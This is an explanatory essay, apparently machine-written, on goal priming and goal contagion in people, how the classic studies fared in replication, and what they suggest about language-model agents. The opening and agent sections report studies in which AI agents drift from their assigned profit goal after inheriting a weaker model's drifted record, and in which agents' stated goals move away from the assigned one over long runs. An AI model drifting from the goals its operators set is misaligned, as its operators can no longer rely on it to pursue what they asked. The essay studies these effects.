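# Goal priming and goal contagion in people: what replicated, and what it can say about AI agents

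## What goal priming and goal contagion are, and why they are compared with AI agents

Goal priming and goal contagion are effects, reported by social psychologists since the 1990s, in which people come to pursue goals they never decided on. In goal priming, a word, image or story that names or suggests a goal makes a person pursue it. In goal contagion, seeing or reading about someone else's goal-directed behaviour makes the observer pursue the same goal by other means. In both cases the person supposedly does not notice the influence. Many of these findings did not replicate when other researchers repeated the studies with larger samples and analysis plans fixed in advance. The ideas still circulate, and a prediction about AI agents follows readily from them.

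Someone who knows the psychology would predict that an AI agent instructed to do one task will adopt a different goal if it comes across files or other agents' records that point towards that goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that seems at first to confirm this. The researchers had AI agents manage a simulated hedge fund with orders to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pressed for lower emissions, which always reduced profit in the simulation. Apart from minor fluctuations, every 2025 model tested kept to profit for 30 steps. The researchers then gave these models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, had drifted towards lowering emissions, and let them continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had kept to profit on their own, continued the drift, while GPT-5.1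 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to profit.

*How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) uses the word "contagion" for the spread of alarm through a simulated crowd of language models, and warns against taking the results as evidence that the agents feel anything or as validation of a model of human crowds. The same caution applies to goals. Describing the trading experiment as "goal contagion" would imply claims from the theory of human goal contagion that the experiment did not test.

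### The two effects and their neighbours

Suppose that Anna, a student, hears one morning that Johan, who is planning a holiday with friends, has spent a month working on a farm. Nobody mentions money. That afternoon she accepts an extra shift at the café where she works. If Johan's story gave her the goal of earning money, and she took the shift for that reason without noticing the connection, this is goal contagion. *Goal Contagion* (Aarts, Gollwitzer and Hassin, 2004) proposed the hypothesis and is the source of the farm story. In its first experiment, students short of money hurried towards a paid task after reading the story. In the paper, a goal is a mental representation of a desired state, which can be an outcome (having money) or a behaviour (working hard).

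In goal priming, a crossword takes Johan's place. Anna fills in "wage", "earn" and "profit" over breakfast and takes the shift in the afternoon. Those words are the prime, something she meets without anyone presenting it as relevant to what she does next. Bargh, Lee-Chai and colleagues argued for this effect in *The Automated Will* (2001), with five experiments on the goals of performing well and cooperating. Goal priming is a much bigger claim than priming in general, because the word has to change what the person is trying to do. Few psychologists dispute that people recognise the word "nurse" faster after reading "doctor". Primes may also affect a judgement. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* describes an early experiment in which people who had unscrambled sentences about hostile acts then rated an ambiguous character as more hostile.

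Goal priming and goal contagion differ in whether anyone names the goal. To decide which experiments to pool in *Do behavioral observations make people catch the goal?* (2021), Brohmer, Eckerstorfer and colleagues counted a study as goal contagion only if participants saw or read about behaviour that implied a goal and the goal itself was not mentioned. If the experimenter names the goal, participants do not have to infer it from the behaviour.

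What Anna did, or something similar, could also have more familiar explanations. If she goes to work on a farm, she may simply be imitating Johan, that is, copying his action. To rule this out, Aarts and colleagues had their participants pursue money through a different action from the one in the story. If she admires Johan and decides to follow his example, he is her role model, and she could tell you so. If her mother tells her to go and earn some money, she is obeying an instruction, and she knows what the goal is, who set it and why she is acting on it.

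Given these distinctions, the trading experiment looks less like goal contagion. The agents that continued the drift were making the same kind of trade as their predecessor, in the same simulation, so copying its earlier moves would have produced the same record as adopting its goal. Obedience is easier to discount, because Menon and colleagues tested it separately with a user message that explicitly told the agent to minimise emissions. How well a model kept to its original instructions in that test poorly predicted whether it would inherit drift.

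### The claimed chain, link by link

Both effects rest on a sequence of steps, and each step could fail while the others hold.

1. Exposure: Anna hears about the farm work, or meets "earn" in the crossword.
2. Goal inference: she works out that Johan is doing it for the money. Goal priming skips this link, because the prime supplies the goal directly.
3. Activation: the idea of earning money becomes more accessible in her mind. Experimenters usually measure this indirectly, for instance by how fast people recognise words related to the goal.
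4. Goal adoption: earning money becomes something she is herself pursuing.
5. Behaviour: she takes the shift.

People often think of a goal without acting on it, so the theory has to explain how an activated goal comes to be adopted. Custers and Aarts (2010) proposed a mechanism in *The Unconscious Will*. Activating a goal prepares the actions that have served it in the past. If the person already associates the goal with something good, activation also sets off a reward signal, and the preparation and the signal together start the pursuit. On this account, a prime works only for goals the person already sees as good, so Anna has to want money already. Aarts and colleagues likewise reported that contagion disappeared when the character in the story pursued his goal in an unacceptable way. The forecast that an AI agent will adopt any goal it encounters therefore goes further than the human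 theory.

Aarts and colleagues also needed to distinguish an adopted goal from an idea that is merely active. They argued that the activation of a concept fades within minutes, whereas a goal should stay active until the person reaches it, so an effect that survives a delay is evidence of a goal. They also looked at whether the effect depended on how much the person wants the outcome and whether the situation offers a sensible way to get it.

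The word "unconscious" means different things at different links. Exposure is usually conscious, as when Anna hears the story about Johan, but some goal priming experiments flash a word too briefly for anyone to see it. According to the theory, inference, activation and adoption all happen without intention or awareness. Anna is conscious of the resulting behaviour, since she knows that she has taken a shift, but she supposedly doesn't know that the story had anything to do with it.

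Psychologists mostly check whether a primed goal was unconscious by asking people afterwards. This is a weak test, because someone who saw the prime may have formed a conscious intention and forgotten it by the time of the questionnaire. Custers and Aarts acknowledge this criticism and rely on the experiments with invisible words to answer it. They add that in those experiments, people who worked harder often reported being more motivated, but their reports did not depend on which prime they received. Custers and Aarts suggest that people infer their motivation after the fact.

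The links need to be considered separately because experiments seldom test the whole chain. According to Brohmer and colleagues, most goal contagion studies measure either activation or behaviour, but not both. If Anna takes the shift, that alone does not show that an inferred goal drove her. An early link can also fail. In the first pilot study of *The effect of psychological distance on automatic goal contagion*, reading about a fellow student's academic rather than social activities did not make the academic goal more salient to readers. The cover story may have been at fault, but a goal has to be activated before readers can adopt it.

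### The statistical terms

Disputes about these effects depend on a few statistical ideas, which one invented experiment can explain. A psychologist tells the farm story to 50 people and a story about volunteering to another 50, then offers everyone ten minutes of paid envelope-stuffing. The farm group averages 53 envelopes and the volunteering group 50. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary around their group's average, is 10 in each group.

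The effect size, d, is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation: (53 − 50) / 10 = 0.3. If scores follow a bell curve and one person is picked at random from each group, the person who heard the farm story will have stuffed more envelopes about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the story made no difference. A related measure, g, corrects d for a slight overestimate in small samples, and here it is 0.298.

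Another 100 people would have given a somewhat different result, and the confidence interval indicates how different. The 95% interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.69. If psychologists repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. This interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The data are compatible with the story having had no effect, or with an effect twice as large as the one observed.

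Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and it depends partly on how many people take part. For a true effect size of 0.3 and 50 people per group, power is about 32%, so about two out of three such studies would miss the effect. Raising power to 80% takes roughly 175 people per group.

Low power does more harm when combined with publication bias, the tendency for significant results to be published and null results to go unpublished. With 50 people per group, a study reaches significance only if it observes a d of about 0.4 or more. If the true effect is 0.3 and journals publish only the significant studies, every published estimate is too high, and their average is slightly above 0.5. If the true effect is zero, about one study in 40 will still reach significance in the predicted direction by chance, and those are the studies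 that will be published.

The psychologist can also reach a false conclusion without hiding a study. She could have timed how quickly people started, or dropped the slowest workers, and if she chooses among such analyses after looking at the data, she will often find one that appears to show an effect. To guard against this, she can preregister the study by recording her hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. In a registered report, a journal reviews that plan and accepts the study before anyone knows the results, so null results get published too.

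Researchers can replicate an experiment directly or conceptually. A direct replication follows the original procedure as closely as possible. Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013), in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, ran two direct replications of the achievement-word experiments by Bargh and colleagues, and neither found the effect. A conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different procedure. For example, Brohmer and colleagues describe two goal contagion studies in which people read about a student with a deadline; one then measured persistence on anagrams and the other the quality of an essay. Success with a new procedure suggests that an effect is general. Failure is much less informative because researchers can always blame the new procedure, so a field that relies mostly on conceptual replications can go a long time without really testing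 an effect.

### What a language-model agent is

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, such as a browser, a file system or a way to execute code. The model produces a request, such as one to open a file. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, then the model runs again on the longer text. This can go on for hundreds of steps. Everything the model receives at a given step is its context, including the goal its operator or user assigned, the documents it has opened, messages from other agents and the record of its earlier steps. When an agent departs from its assigned goal over a long run, researchers call this goal drift. Anna can tell her mother's order from breakfast gossip by who is speaking and in what tone. A language model receives both as text,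 so any difference in their authority has to come from labels in that text and from how developers trained the model to treat them.

Some of what agents encounter resembles a prime more than an example to follow. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) put an agent in a grid world where it had to reach a target square, and included a key with no door for it to open. The key systematically affected the agent's behaviour. This doesn't show that the agent adopted the goal of getting the key, since keys are usually useful in game-like worlds and the model may have learned this in training.

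Researchers can also ask an agent what its goal is, much as psychologists question their participants. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), agents pursued an interim goal before having to switch to another. The longer the interim phase lasted, the further their stated goals moved from the assigned one, broadly in line with their behaviour. In the human theory, by contrast, people's behaviour shifts while their reports of their motivation stay the same.

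The comparison raises two questions. The first is which of the five links hold in people when studies have enough participants and researchers can't pick among the results afterwards. The second is which of those links have a counterpart in a language-model agent.

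## From a word to a behaviour: goal priming experiments and their repeats

### How a cue could start a goal

The psychologist John Bargh proposed in 1990 that a situation can activate a goal without the person deciding to pursue it. Gollwitzer and Bargh, in *Automaticity in Goal Pursuit*, call this the auto-motive model. They derive it from an older idea about memory, that things which are often active in the mind together become linked, so that one later calls up the other. Suppose Anna has competed with her brother since childhood. Hundreds of times, she has wanted to beat him when he was around and has used her usual ways of winning. Eventually, seeing him walk into the room activates the goal of competing and the habits that serve it, even when she doesn't intend to compete.

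The model's bolder claim is that an activated goal has the same effects on thought and behaviour as a goal the person has chosen. Tanya Chartrand and Bargh tested this in 1996. An earlier study had found that people told to form an impression of someone from a list of behaviours later remember more of the list, and organise it better, than people told to memorise it. Chartrand and Bargh replaced those instructions with a task in which participants unscrambled sentences containing either words like "judge" and "evaluate" or words like "retain" and "absorb". Participants then read 16 behaviours and took a surprise memory test. Those who had seen the impression words remembered more and organised it better, as the people told to form an impression had in the earlier study.

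Word puzzles are a shortcut, though, because in the model it is mostly situations and people that set off the goals they have coincided with. An experiment by Fitzsimons and Bargh (2003), which Gollwitzer and Bargh also describe, came closer to the model by reminding participants of their mothers. Those who generally tried to make their mothers proud did better on a verbal test after the reminder, but not without it. The reminder had no effect on participants who had other goals with their mothers, such as friendship or helping them. This tests the model better than a word list does, since it checks whether the effect depends on an existing link between the person and the goal.

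If the word "succeed" improves people's puzzle scores, that doesn't yet show that a goal was responsible. The word may only have made the puzzle look like a test, or it may have set off one particular habit, such as working fast. Bargh and colleagues predicted that a goal would grow stronger over a delay until the person reached it, and that it would keep people at a task when something more pleasant was on offer. In one of their experiments, people who had come across achievement words persisted longer with word puzzles even though they could have looked at cartoons. The farm-story experiments later addressed the same problem by looking at delay and at how much people wanted the outcome.

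All of this would show that a goal was at work, but not that it was unconscious. To show that it was unconscious, Gollwitzer and Bargh rely on a cooperation experiment from the 2001 paper. Before a negotiation task, some participants were exposed to words about cooperating, and others were explicitly told to cooperate. Both the words and the instructions increased cooperation. Participants then rated how hard they had tried to cooperate. These ratings matched the behaviour of the instructed participants, but had close to zero correlation with the behaviour of those who had only seen the words. This is suggestive, but careless ratings also produce correlations near zero, and participants who hadn't been asked to cooperate had little reason to keep track of how hard they were trying.

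### The achievement words

In the first experiment by Bargh and colleagues, 78 people began with a word-search puzzle. Some looked for achievement words such as "compete", "succeed" and "win", and the others for words such as "ranch", "carpet" and "river". Everyone then did more word searches, and those who had seen the achievement words found significantly more words. Harris and colleagues estimate an effect size of d = 0.70 from the published statistics. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* gives the average in psychological research as 0.4 to 0.5, well below this estimate.

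Another experiment in the paper tested whether goals grow stronger over time. Some participants spent five minutes drawing their family tree between the first puzzle and the later ones, and the delay more than doubled the effect of the achievement words. By the paper's criterion, this was the best sign that the words had set off a goal.

More than 1,100 publications had cited the paper by the time Harris and colleagues, mostly at the University of California, San Diego, repeated these two experiments. Bargh helped when they asked for his materials, but only fragments survived, so they rebuilt the puzzles from the published description, with some changes. The original study had apparently used a single puzzle for each condition. If more of the words in the achievement puzzle happened to run along a particular diagonal, and the later puzzles shared that pattern, the achievement group would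 have had better practice. Harris and colleagues therefore made five versions for each condition. They also folded the puzzles, taped them shut and had participants draw one from a box, so that the experimenter could not know who had which words.

In the first repeat, which analysed 98 people, those primed with achievement words found slightly fewer words than the others, averaging 17.8 out of 30 compared with 19.4 (d = −0.24, 95% interval −0.64 to 0.15). The second repeat included the five-minute delay. Its 66 participants found an average of 19.28 words after the achievement puzzle and 19.29 after the neutral one (d = −0.03, 95% interval −0.52 to 0.45).

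If the true effect were 0.70, the first repeat would have had a 93% chance of detecting it and the second an 80% chance, so the chance of both missing it would have been only about 1 in 70. A small effect is harder to exclude because, as Harris and colleagues point out, neither repeat had even a 20% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20, and the original experiment had less chance still. They averaged the original with their first repeat and got d = 0.16, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.46, but that average takes the original result at face value. Averaging just the two repeats, weighted by their precision, gives about −0.16, with an interval from roughly −0.46 to 0.15. The achievement words may have some tiny effect, but it is very unlikely to be close to the size published in 2001.

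Bargh reviewed the paper and suggested that the experimenter's absence from the room in San Diego might have mattered. Harris and colleagues answered that other researchers were publishing successful goal priming studies run over the internet, with no experimenter present. They had also noticed that some standardised scores in a figure in the 2001 paper did not average to zero, even though standardised scores must. Bargh acknowledged errors in the figure but said they had not affected the analysis.

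Other repeats of goal priming also failed. The San Diego laboratory had already failed to reproduce a study on priming the goal of honesty. Baruch Eitam and colleagues had reported that achievement words help people on tasks that involve learning a pattern unintentionally, but *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* cites a preregistered, near-exact repeat with high power that did not find this. Engeser and Baumann (2014), who defend goal priming, write that other researchers replicated the effect of achievement words, and name three papers. One of these, by Hart and Albarracín, found the effect in only some of the participants and the reverse in others, so it gives the original claim doubtful support, though it matters a good deal for the defence of the theory.

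### Old age, professors, money and hostility

The most famous priming experiments are not about goals. Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows reported in 1996 that people who had read words associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "bingo", walked more slowly as they left the laboratory. The proposed mechanism was a "perception-behaviour link", in which thinking about a type of person makes the behaviour associated with that type more likely. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues (2012) repeated the experiment with more participants and automatic timing, and found no slowing.

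Doyen and colleagues then ran a second experiment to test whether the experimenters' expectations affected the result. They led half the experimenters to expect that the old-age words would slow people down, and the other half to expect the opposite. This time participants did walk more slowly after the old-age words, but only if their experimenter expected it. The experimenters' manner had presumably influenced them. The puzzles in San Diego were taped shut to guard against this kind of influence.

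Professor priming also involves a stereotype. Ap Dijksterhuis and Ad van Knippenberg reported in 1998 that people primed with professors did 13% better on a trivia test than people primed with soccer hooligans. David Shanks and colleagues (2013) ran nine studies of this effect, with a total of 475 participants, and could not reproduce it. Forty laboratories then tried to reproduce it in a registered replication report (O'Donnell and colleagues, 2018), following a procedure that Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg had used in two later studies. The 23 laboratories that met all the requirements tested 4,493 people and found a difference of 0.14 percentage points between the professor and hooligan groups.

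Money priming is harder to classify because money is a concept, not a goal or a type of person, but many of the reported effects look motivational. Kathleen Vohs, Nicole Mead and Miranda Goode reported in 2006 that reminders of money make people work harder at difficult tasks and make them less willing to help others. Eugene Caruso, Vohs and two colleagues (2013) reported that such reminders also make people more favourable to free markets. *Selection Bias, Vote Counting, and Money-Priming Effects* (Vadillo, Hardwicke and Shanks, 2016) describes later attempts to reproduce the free-market effect. Doug Rohrer and colleagues ran six experiments, taking care to copy the originals and to test enough people, and none gave a significant result. Most of the 36 laboratories that tested the effect in the Many Labs project also failed to reproduce it.

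Caruso later ran a large test with Oren Shapira and Justin Landy (2017), which is unusually informative because it measured whether reminders of money brought money to mind as well as whether they changed behaviour. In three preregistered experiments with 4,649 participants, they tried five kinds of reminder. Four brought money to mind, but none consistently changed anything else the researchers measured, including how long people persisted at a task.

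In hostility priming, a concept is supposed to change a judgement. In an early scrambled-sentence experiment by Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer (1979), hostile sentences raised ratings of an ambiguous character's hostility by about three points on an eleven-point scale. When more than 20 laboratories repeated the experiment (McCarthy and colleagues, 2018), the difference was 0.08 points.

Someone could reject the slow-walking and professor results and still believe in the auto-motive model, because in that model people act on a prime to get an outcome they want. The achievement and honesty repeats are more direct evidence about goal priming. But the goal and stereotype experiments came partly from the same laboratories and used the same methods, such as scrambled sentences and small groups of students tested once. When those methods turn out to produce false results about stereotypes, results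 about goals that depend on them become less credible too.

### Seventy repeats and who ran them

A list of failed repeats may be selective. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) tried to collect every repeat, whether it failed or succeeded. They searched a database of psychology papers in spring 2020, along with reference lists and conference programmes. They included a repeat only if it named the original experiment and followed its methods as closely as possible, and if the original had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The outcome had to be a judgement, an attitude or a behaviour, which excludes studies showing only that "nurse" comes to mind faster after "doctor". This left 70 repeats of 49 findings. The collection covers social priming in general, so it mixes goals, stereotypes and concepts.

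The original studies tested 3,087 people in total, and the repeats tested 30,372. The average effect size was 0.72 in the originals and 0.14 in the repeats, and only 12 of the 70 repeats were significant in the original direction. All 12 came from the 18 repeats whose team included at least one of the original study's authors. Those 18 had an average effect of d = 0.40. The other 52 repeats, run by independent teams, had an average effect of d = 0.002, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.03.

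If none of the effects existed, we would expect one or two of the 52 repeats to succeed by luck, and there would be about a 27% chance that none did. If every effect were real and each repeat had only a 30% chance of detecting it, the probability of 52 failures would be less than one in a hundred million. Together, the failures of the independent repeats are what we would expect if the primes did nothing.

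The original researchers might do so much better because they know how to create the right conditions. They might also convey their expectations to participants, as Doyen's experimenters apparently did, choose among analyses after seeing the data, or leave failed repeats unpublished. Only one of the 12 successful repeats was preregistered, which makes the last two explanations easier to believe, but nobody assigned findings to teams at random, and we can't separate these causes using the tally alone.

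Independent teams may also have chosen to repeat the findings they trusted least. Mac Giolla and colleagues acknowledge that the 35 findings these teams tested, out of 49, could be an especially fragile part of the literature. They conclude, fairly modestly given their numbers, that the burden of proof now lies with people who believe in social priming, who need some successful independent repeats.

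Averages over the published literature are still positive. Weingarten, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *From Primed Concepts to Action*, found a small effect of word primes on behaviour across 133 studies. *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship* reports an effect of d = 0.44 for primed achievement goals. But these averages are drawn mostly from the kind of study whose reliability is in question.

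### The case for the defence

The same procedure may not have the same effect on different people. Joseph Cesario argued this in *Priming, Replication, and the Hardest Science* (2014), and Wolfgang Stroebe and Fritz Strack made a similar argument the same year. In their view, priming effects are very sensitive to context, and psychologists do not yet know which features of the context matter. These unknown features are often called hidden moderators. If a repeat fails, the original result may have been a fluke, or the new setting may have lacked a condition that nobody knew was necessary. For example, "bingo" may suggest old age to an American student but not to a Belgian one. Ramscar and colleagues (2015) raised the related objection that the French words in the walking repeat were rarer in everyday use than the English originals and might therefore have primed less.

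The auto-motive model itself implies that a prime works only on people who have the right link in memory, as in the experiment with mothers. Anyone who accepts the model should therefore expect some failures, so attributing a failure to a missing link is not special pleading.

However, the hidden-moderator model does not predict 52 failed repeats. If hidden conditions decided whether a prime works, some independent teams should have met them by luck and others not. The true effect would then differ from repeat to repeat, and the results would vary more than chance alone could explain. Mac Giolla and colleagues found instead that random sampling accounts for virtually all of the variation among the independent results. Hidden moderators could therefore explain the record only if the necessary conditions were present in the original laboratories and absent in practically every other one.

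The specific moderators that defenders have proposed have found little support. Vohs replied to the failed money experiments that three of the five original experiments had used students at the University of Chicago, who might think well of money because the university is famous for economics. Vadillo and colleagues call this explanation speculative, though legitimate in principle. Caruso, Shapira and Landy looked for differences between social and demographic groups in their much larger samples and found only a few, which were not consistent across experiments. The Dutch researchers' own new studies of professor priming suggested that it works on men but not on women, but the 23 laboratories tested this and found no effect on either.

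Vohs also defended money priming by the number of successes. She listed 63 results and counted 165 experiments on money in all, with outcomes ranging from fear of death to feeling cold. This defence fits poorly with the appeal to hidden moderators. If the effect is so delicate that it disappears in careful copies of the original procedure, it is hard to see how dozens of teams could keep finding it with new procedures, outcomes and participants. Vadillo and colleagues have a simpler explanation, that the list is a biased selection. According to their models, results far from significance had almost no chance of being included.

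A more specific version of the defence is that a prime can mean different things to different people. Hart and Albarracín (2009) measured people's general motivation to achieve and then showed them achievement words. The words activated a goal to achieve and inhibited the goal of having fun in people with high achievement motivation, but activated the goal of having fun in people with low achievement motivation. If this is right, the two effects would cancel out in a sample with equal numbers of both kinds of people, which might explain the San Diego results.

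The published numbers allow a rough check of this idea. If the achievement words raised the scores of half the participants by 0.7 standard deviations and lowered those of the other half by the same amount, the standard deviation in that group would be about 22% larger than in the neutral group. In the first repeat by Harris and colleagues, it was 11% larger after the achievement words. In the second it was 8% smaller. These results give the idea no real support, but groups of 30 to 50 people are too small to exclude it. A proper test would measure achievement motivation beforehand in a large sample and state in advance who should improve and who should get worse. Even if that test supported the idea, the 2001 result would need further explanation, because the achievement words raised the average of the whole group in that experiment.

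Some defenders have argued that the independent repeats failed because the researchers lacked the original experimenters' skill. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that more than 160 researchers took part in those repeats, so the skill would have to be very rare. Stroebe (2019) argues that a failed repeat refutes only one application of a theory, not the theory itself. Mac Giolla and colleagues accept this for a single failure, but it is less persuasive for 35 different findings, none of which held up when independent researchers repeated them.

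The defenders' best evidence comes from a different kind of experiment. Keith Payne, Jazmin Brown-Iannuzzi and Chris Loersch (2016) had people choose whether to bet or pass on each trial of a gambling game, and used words to nudge the choice. In all six experiments, with 988 participants in total, the words influenced betting when the right choice was uncertain. This happened both when people could see the words and had been warned to ignore them, and when the words appeared too briefly to see.

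The design explains much of this reliability. The classic experiments showed two groups of people different sets of words and measured each person once. People differ a lot in how well they do word searches or how fast they walk, and these differences easily hide a small effect. Payne and colleagues compared each person's choices after one kind of word with the same person's choices after another, over many trials, which removed the differences between people from the comparison. The reliable priming of "nurse" by "doctor" also comes from experiments of this kind. Harris and colleagues report that when Pashler and colleagues converted one such data set to the scale that social priming studies use, the effect was only d = 0.06. An effect that small can be real, but a study with 50 people per group would almost never find it.

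The tally of 70 repeats does not count against Payne's experiments, because Mac Giolla and colleagues excluded studies that compared people with themselves, which rarely report the figures needed to calculate a comparable effect size. The claim that independent repeats of social priming always fail therefore applies only to experiments that compare separate groups. These include the experiments on achievement words, slow walking and professors. Their effects were supposed to be large and visible after a single exposure, so success with a different design can't make up for their failed repeats.

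Shanks replied in 2017 that the gambling experiments misunderstand what the controversy is about. For goal priming in particular, he has a point. A word about betting, shown just before a choice between betting and passing, can influence the choice simply by making one answer come to mind more readily, much as seeing "doctor" makes "nurse" easier to recognise. The player does not need to want anything new. The influence does not have to survive a delay, grow stronger, or keep anyone at a task they would rather leave, which are the signs Bargh and colleagues used to tell a goal from an idea. Evidence of a goal would require something like players who, five minutes after seeing the last word, make an effort to find another game to bet on.

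## From another person's behaviour to one's own goal: goal contagion experiments and their repeats

Unlike goal priming, goal contagion depends on people working out a goal from another person's behaviour. Several later experiments checked both whether participants had worked out the goal and whether they acted on it.

### The farm, the pub and the expectant father

In the first experiment by Aarts and colleagues, 83 Dutch students had thirty seconds to read a five-sentence story about Johan's holiday plans. The two versions differed only in the last sentence, where Johan spends a month before the holiday either working on a farm or volunteering at a community centre. A message on the screen then told all the students that they had one more task to do, and that they could earn money in a final task if enough time was left. The students believed this part of the session would stop after ten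 minutes, so anyone who wanted the money had a reason to hurry.

The researchers timed how long the students took to dismiss the message and to finish the remaining task, clicking on boxes. Students who had read about the farm dismissed the message after 9.2 seconds on average, compared with 10.9 for the others, and finished clicking after 115 seconds, compared with 121. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = .09 and p = .08). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the story had no effect, and psychologists usually call a result significant only if it is below .05.

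The claim of contagion depends on comparing students who needed money with those who did not. Towards the end of the experiment, 53 of the 83 students said they did not have enough to live on. Among these 53, those who had read about the farm dismissed the message after an average of 8.1 seconds, compared with 11.2 for those who had not, and finished clicking after 111 seconds, compared with 122. Among the other 30, the story made almost no difference. For the students who needed money, the published averages and standard deviations imply effects of roughly d = 1.0 and 0.9, about twice the average in psychological research.

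The theory predicts this pattern, but a significant effect in one group and no significant effect in the other does not show that contagion depends on need, because the two effects might differ only by chance. The difference between the effects was significant for the message (p < .03) but not for the clicking (p = .07). If the farm story speeds up only the students who need money, it takes about four times as many participants to show that the two groups respond differently as to show that the needy students respond at all.

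Aarts and colleagues then tested another goal, casual sex, in heterosexual men. In the new story, Bas meets Natasha, a friend from college, in a pub, walks her home and asks whether he may come in. In the control story, he stays in the pub and watches people dance. The men then gave written feedback on a dull computer task that another student had supposedly designed. The researchers treated giving feedback as a way of pursuing the goal because men in a pilot study had thought that a student who gave a woman more helpful feedback was more likely to get a date with her. In the second experiment, with 48 men, those who had read that Bas asked to come in gave more feedback than the control readers if the designer was called Ellen, but not if the designer was called Edwin. If the story had simply made the men friendlier, they should have given Edwin more feedback too.

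The third experiment tested whether the effect would last. All 65 men gave feedback to Ellen, but about half first spent five minutes drawing figures. In an experiment by Wilson and Capitman (1982), a boy-meets-girl story had made men friendlier towards a woman immediately afterwards, but not after four minutes of doing something else. The extra help for Ellen persisted after the delay but did not significantly increase, whereas the effect of the achievement words had grown in the experiment by Bargh and colleagues. Aarts and colleagues suggested afterwards that the sex goal may have been near full strength from the start.

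The men who gave feedback without a delay went through almost exactly the same procedure as those who had helped Ellen in the second experiment. The published figures imply an effect of about d = 1.2 in the second experiment and 0.4 in the third. With fewer than 20 men in each group, the individual estimates are so imprecise that a gap this large can easily arise by chance.

In the fourth experiment, 72 men read the control story, the original story about Natasha, or a version in which Bas tells her about the upcoming birth of his child. A pilot group had found Bas's intentions much less acceptable in that version. The original story again increased the help men gave a woman, but the expectant-father version did not.

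The last two experiments were designed to find the reason and did not measure help again. In one, 48 men listed what Bas was trying to do. Most readers of each doorstep story put sex first, so the two groups had inferred the goal about equally well. In the other, 52 men had 1.5 seconds to say whether they wanted to do various things. They said yes to the two sexual activities 63% of the time after the expectant-father story, 92% after the original doorstep story and 89% after the control story.

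The 2004 experiments therefore already showed that people can infer a goal without adopting it. Men who read about the expectant father knew what he was after but did not act on it. Among the other men, the original doorstep story hardly raised ratings of desire for sex, which were close to the maximum anyway. Aarts and colleagues conclude that the story increased the accessibility of a goal the men already valued. On that reading, goal contagion is more like being reminded of one's own goal than acquiring someone else's.

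### Working out what someone is after

People readily infer a goal if the story is clear enough. When Aarts and colleagues asked 39 students what Johan was trying to do, 18 of the 20 who had read about the farm said he wanted to earn money, compared with one of the 19 who had read about volunteering.

Corcoran, Brohmer and colleagues (2020), in *When your goals inspire my goals*, adapted the story for students in Graz, Austria. Their protagonist plans either to work in a supermarket or to volunteer as an intern at a community centre. Early versions stayed close to the original and mentioned a coming holiday with friends. Only 36% of those who read about the supermarket named money as the goal. The researchers removed the holiday, which had offered readers other goals to name, and the figure rose to 84%, compared with 9% of those who read about the internship. The details around an action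 can therefore change how many readers infer a particular goal from it. A researcher who finds no contagion can't rule out an unclear story without checking whether readers inferred the goal.

However, someone asked about Johan's goal may infer it only because of the question, whereas the theory requires people to infer it unprompted. Psychologists therefore use indirect measures. Brohmer, Fauler and colleagues (2019), in *Inspired to Lend a Hand?*, describe experiments by Hassin, Aarts and Ferguson in which people read sentences about, for example, a girl buying tools at a DIY shop. Words related to the implied goal, such as "manual labour", then became more active in readers' minds.

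Corcoran and colleagues describe a cartoon of moving shapes that Dik and Aarts (2007) used. A small ball tries to free a kite from a tree. A big ball goes to a square that has a ladder and four closed doors, and tries one or more of the doors. The more doors it tried, the more accessible words about helping became to viewers. In another experiment, viewers who saw more effort were also more willing to fill in an extra questionnaire unpaid.

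These experiments used two common measures. In a word-completion task, people produce words from a cue such as a first letter, and the experimenter notes whether words related to the goal come up early. In a lexical decision task, people decide as fast as possible whether a string of letters is a word, and quick responses to "wage" or "salary" suggest that money is on their mind.

Suppose Anna reads about Johan's month on the farm and then recognises "wage" unusually fast. She may have worked out that Johan wants money, she may want money herself, or the story may just have made her think about money. Any of these would make her faster. Such measures can show that an idea is active, but not whether it is a goal or whose goal it is. Corcoran and colleagues point out that researchers have nevertheless used them in some experiments as evidence that people inferred a goal, and in others as evidence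 that people adopted one.

These measures can also miss an idea that people evidently have. In their second experiment, Corcoran and colleagues gave 380 people thirty seconds to write down one-syllable words beginning with G. If the supermarket story had brought money to mind, "Geld", the German for money, should have come up earlier. Hardly anyone wrote it after either story, yet people readily named the protagonist's goal when asked. Perhaps people don't infer the goal unprompted, or perhaps there are too many other words beginning with G. Too few people wrote "Geld" to tell which explanation is right.

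*The effect of psychological distance on automatic goal contagion*, by Janet Wessler and Jochim Hansen, reports similar trouble with stories about a student called Anita, who either studies or socialises a lot. After the first pilot failed, Wessler and Hansen made the stories longer and added a lexical decision task. The 51 participants in the second pilot responded faster to social words than to academic ones after reading about the sociable Anita, but equally fast to both after reading about the studious one. This pattern was no longer significant when they excluded the 12 people who suspected the story was meant to influence them. Wessler and Hansen took the pilot as a sign that the stories worked, although the evidence of activation came from readers of the social story and their main experiments measured uptake of the academic goal.

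### Acting on the inferred goal

Corcoran and colleagues tested 840 people in three preregistered experiments. Only the last, which tested 300 students and was part of a registered report, measured whether people took up the goal. The students filled in a questionnaire about how important earning money was to them and came to the laboratory at least three days later. There, the researchers measured how fast each student worked so they could adjust for individual differences. The students then read about the supermarket or the internship and listed words beginning with G.

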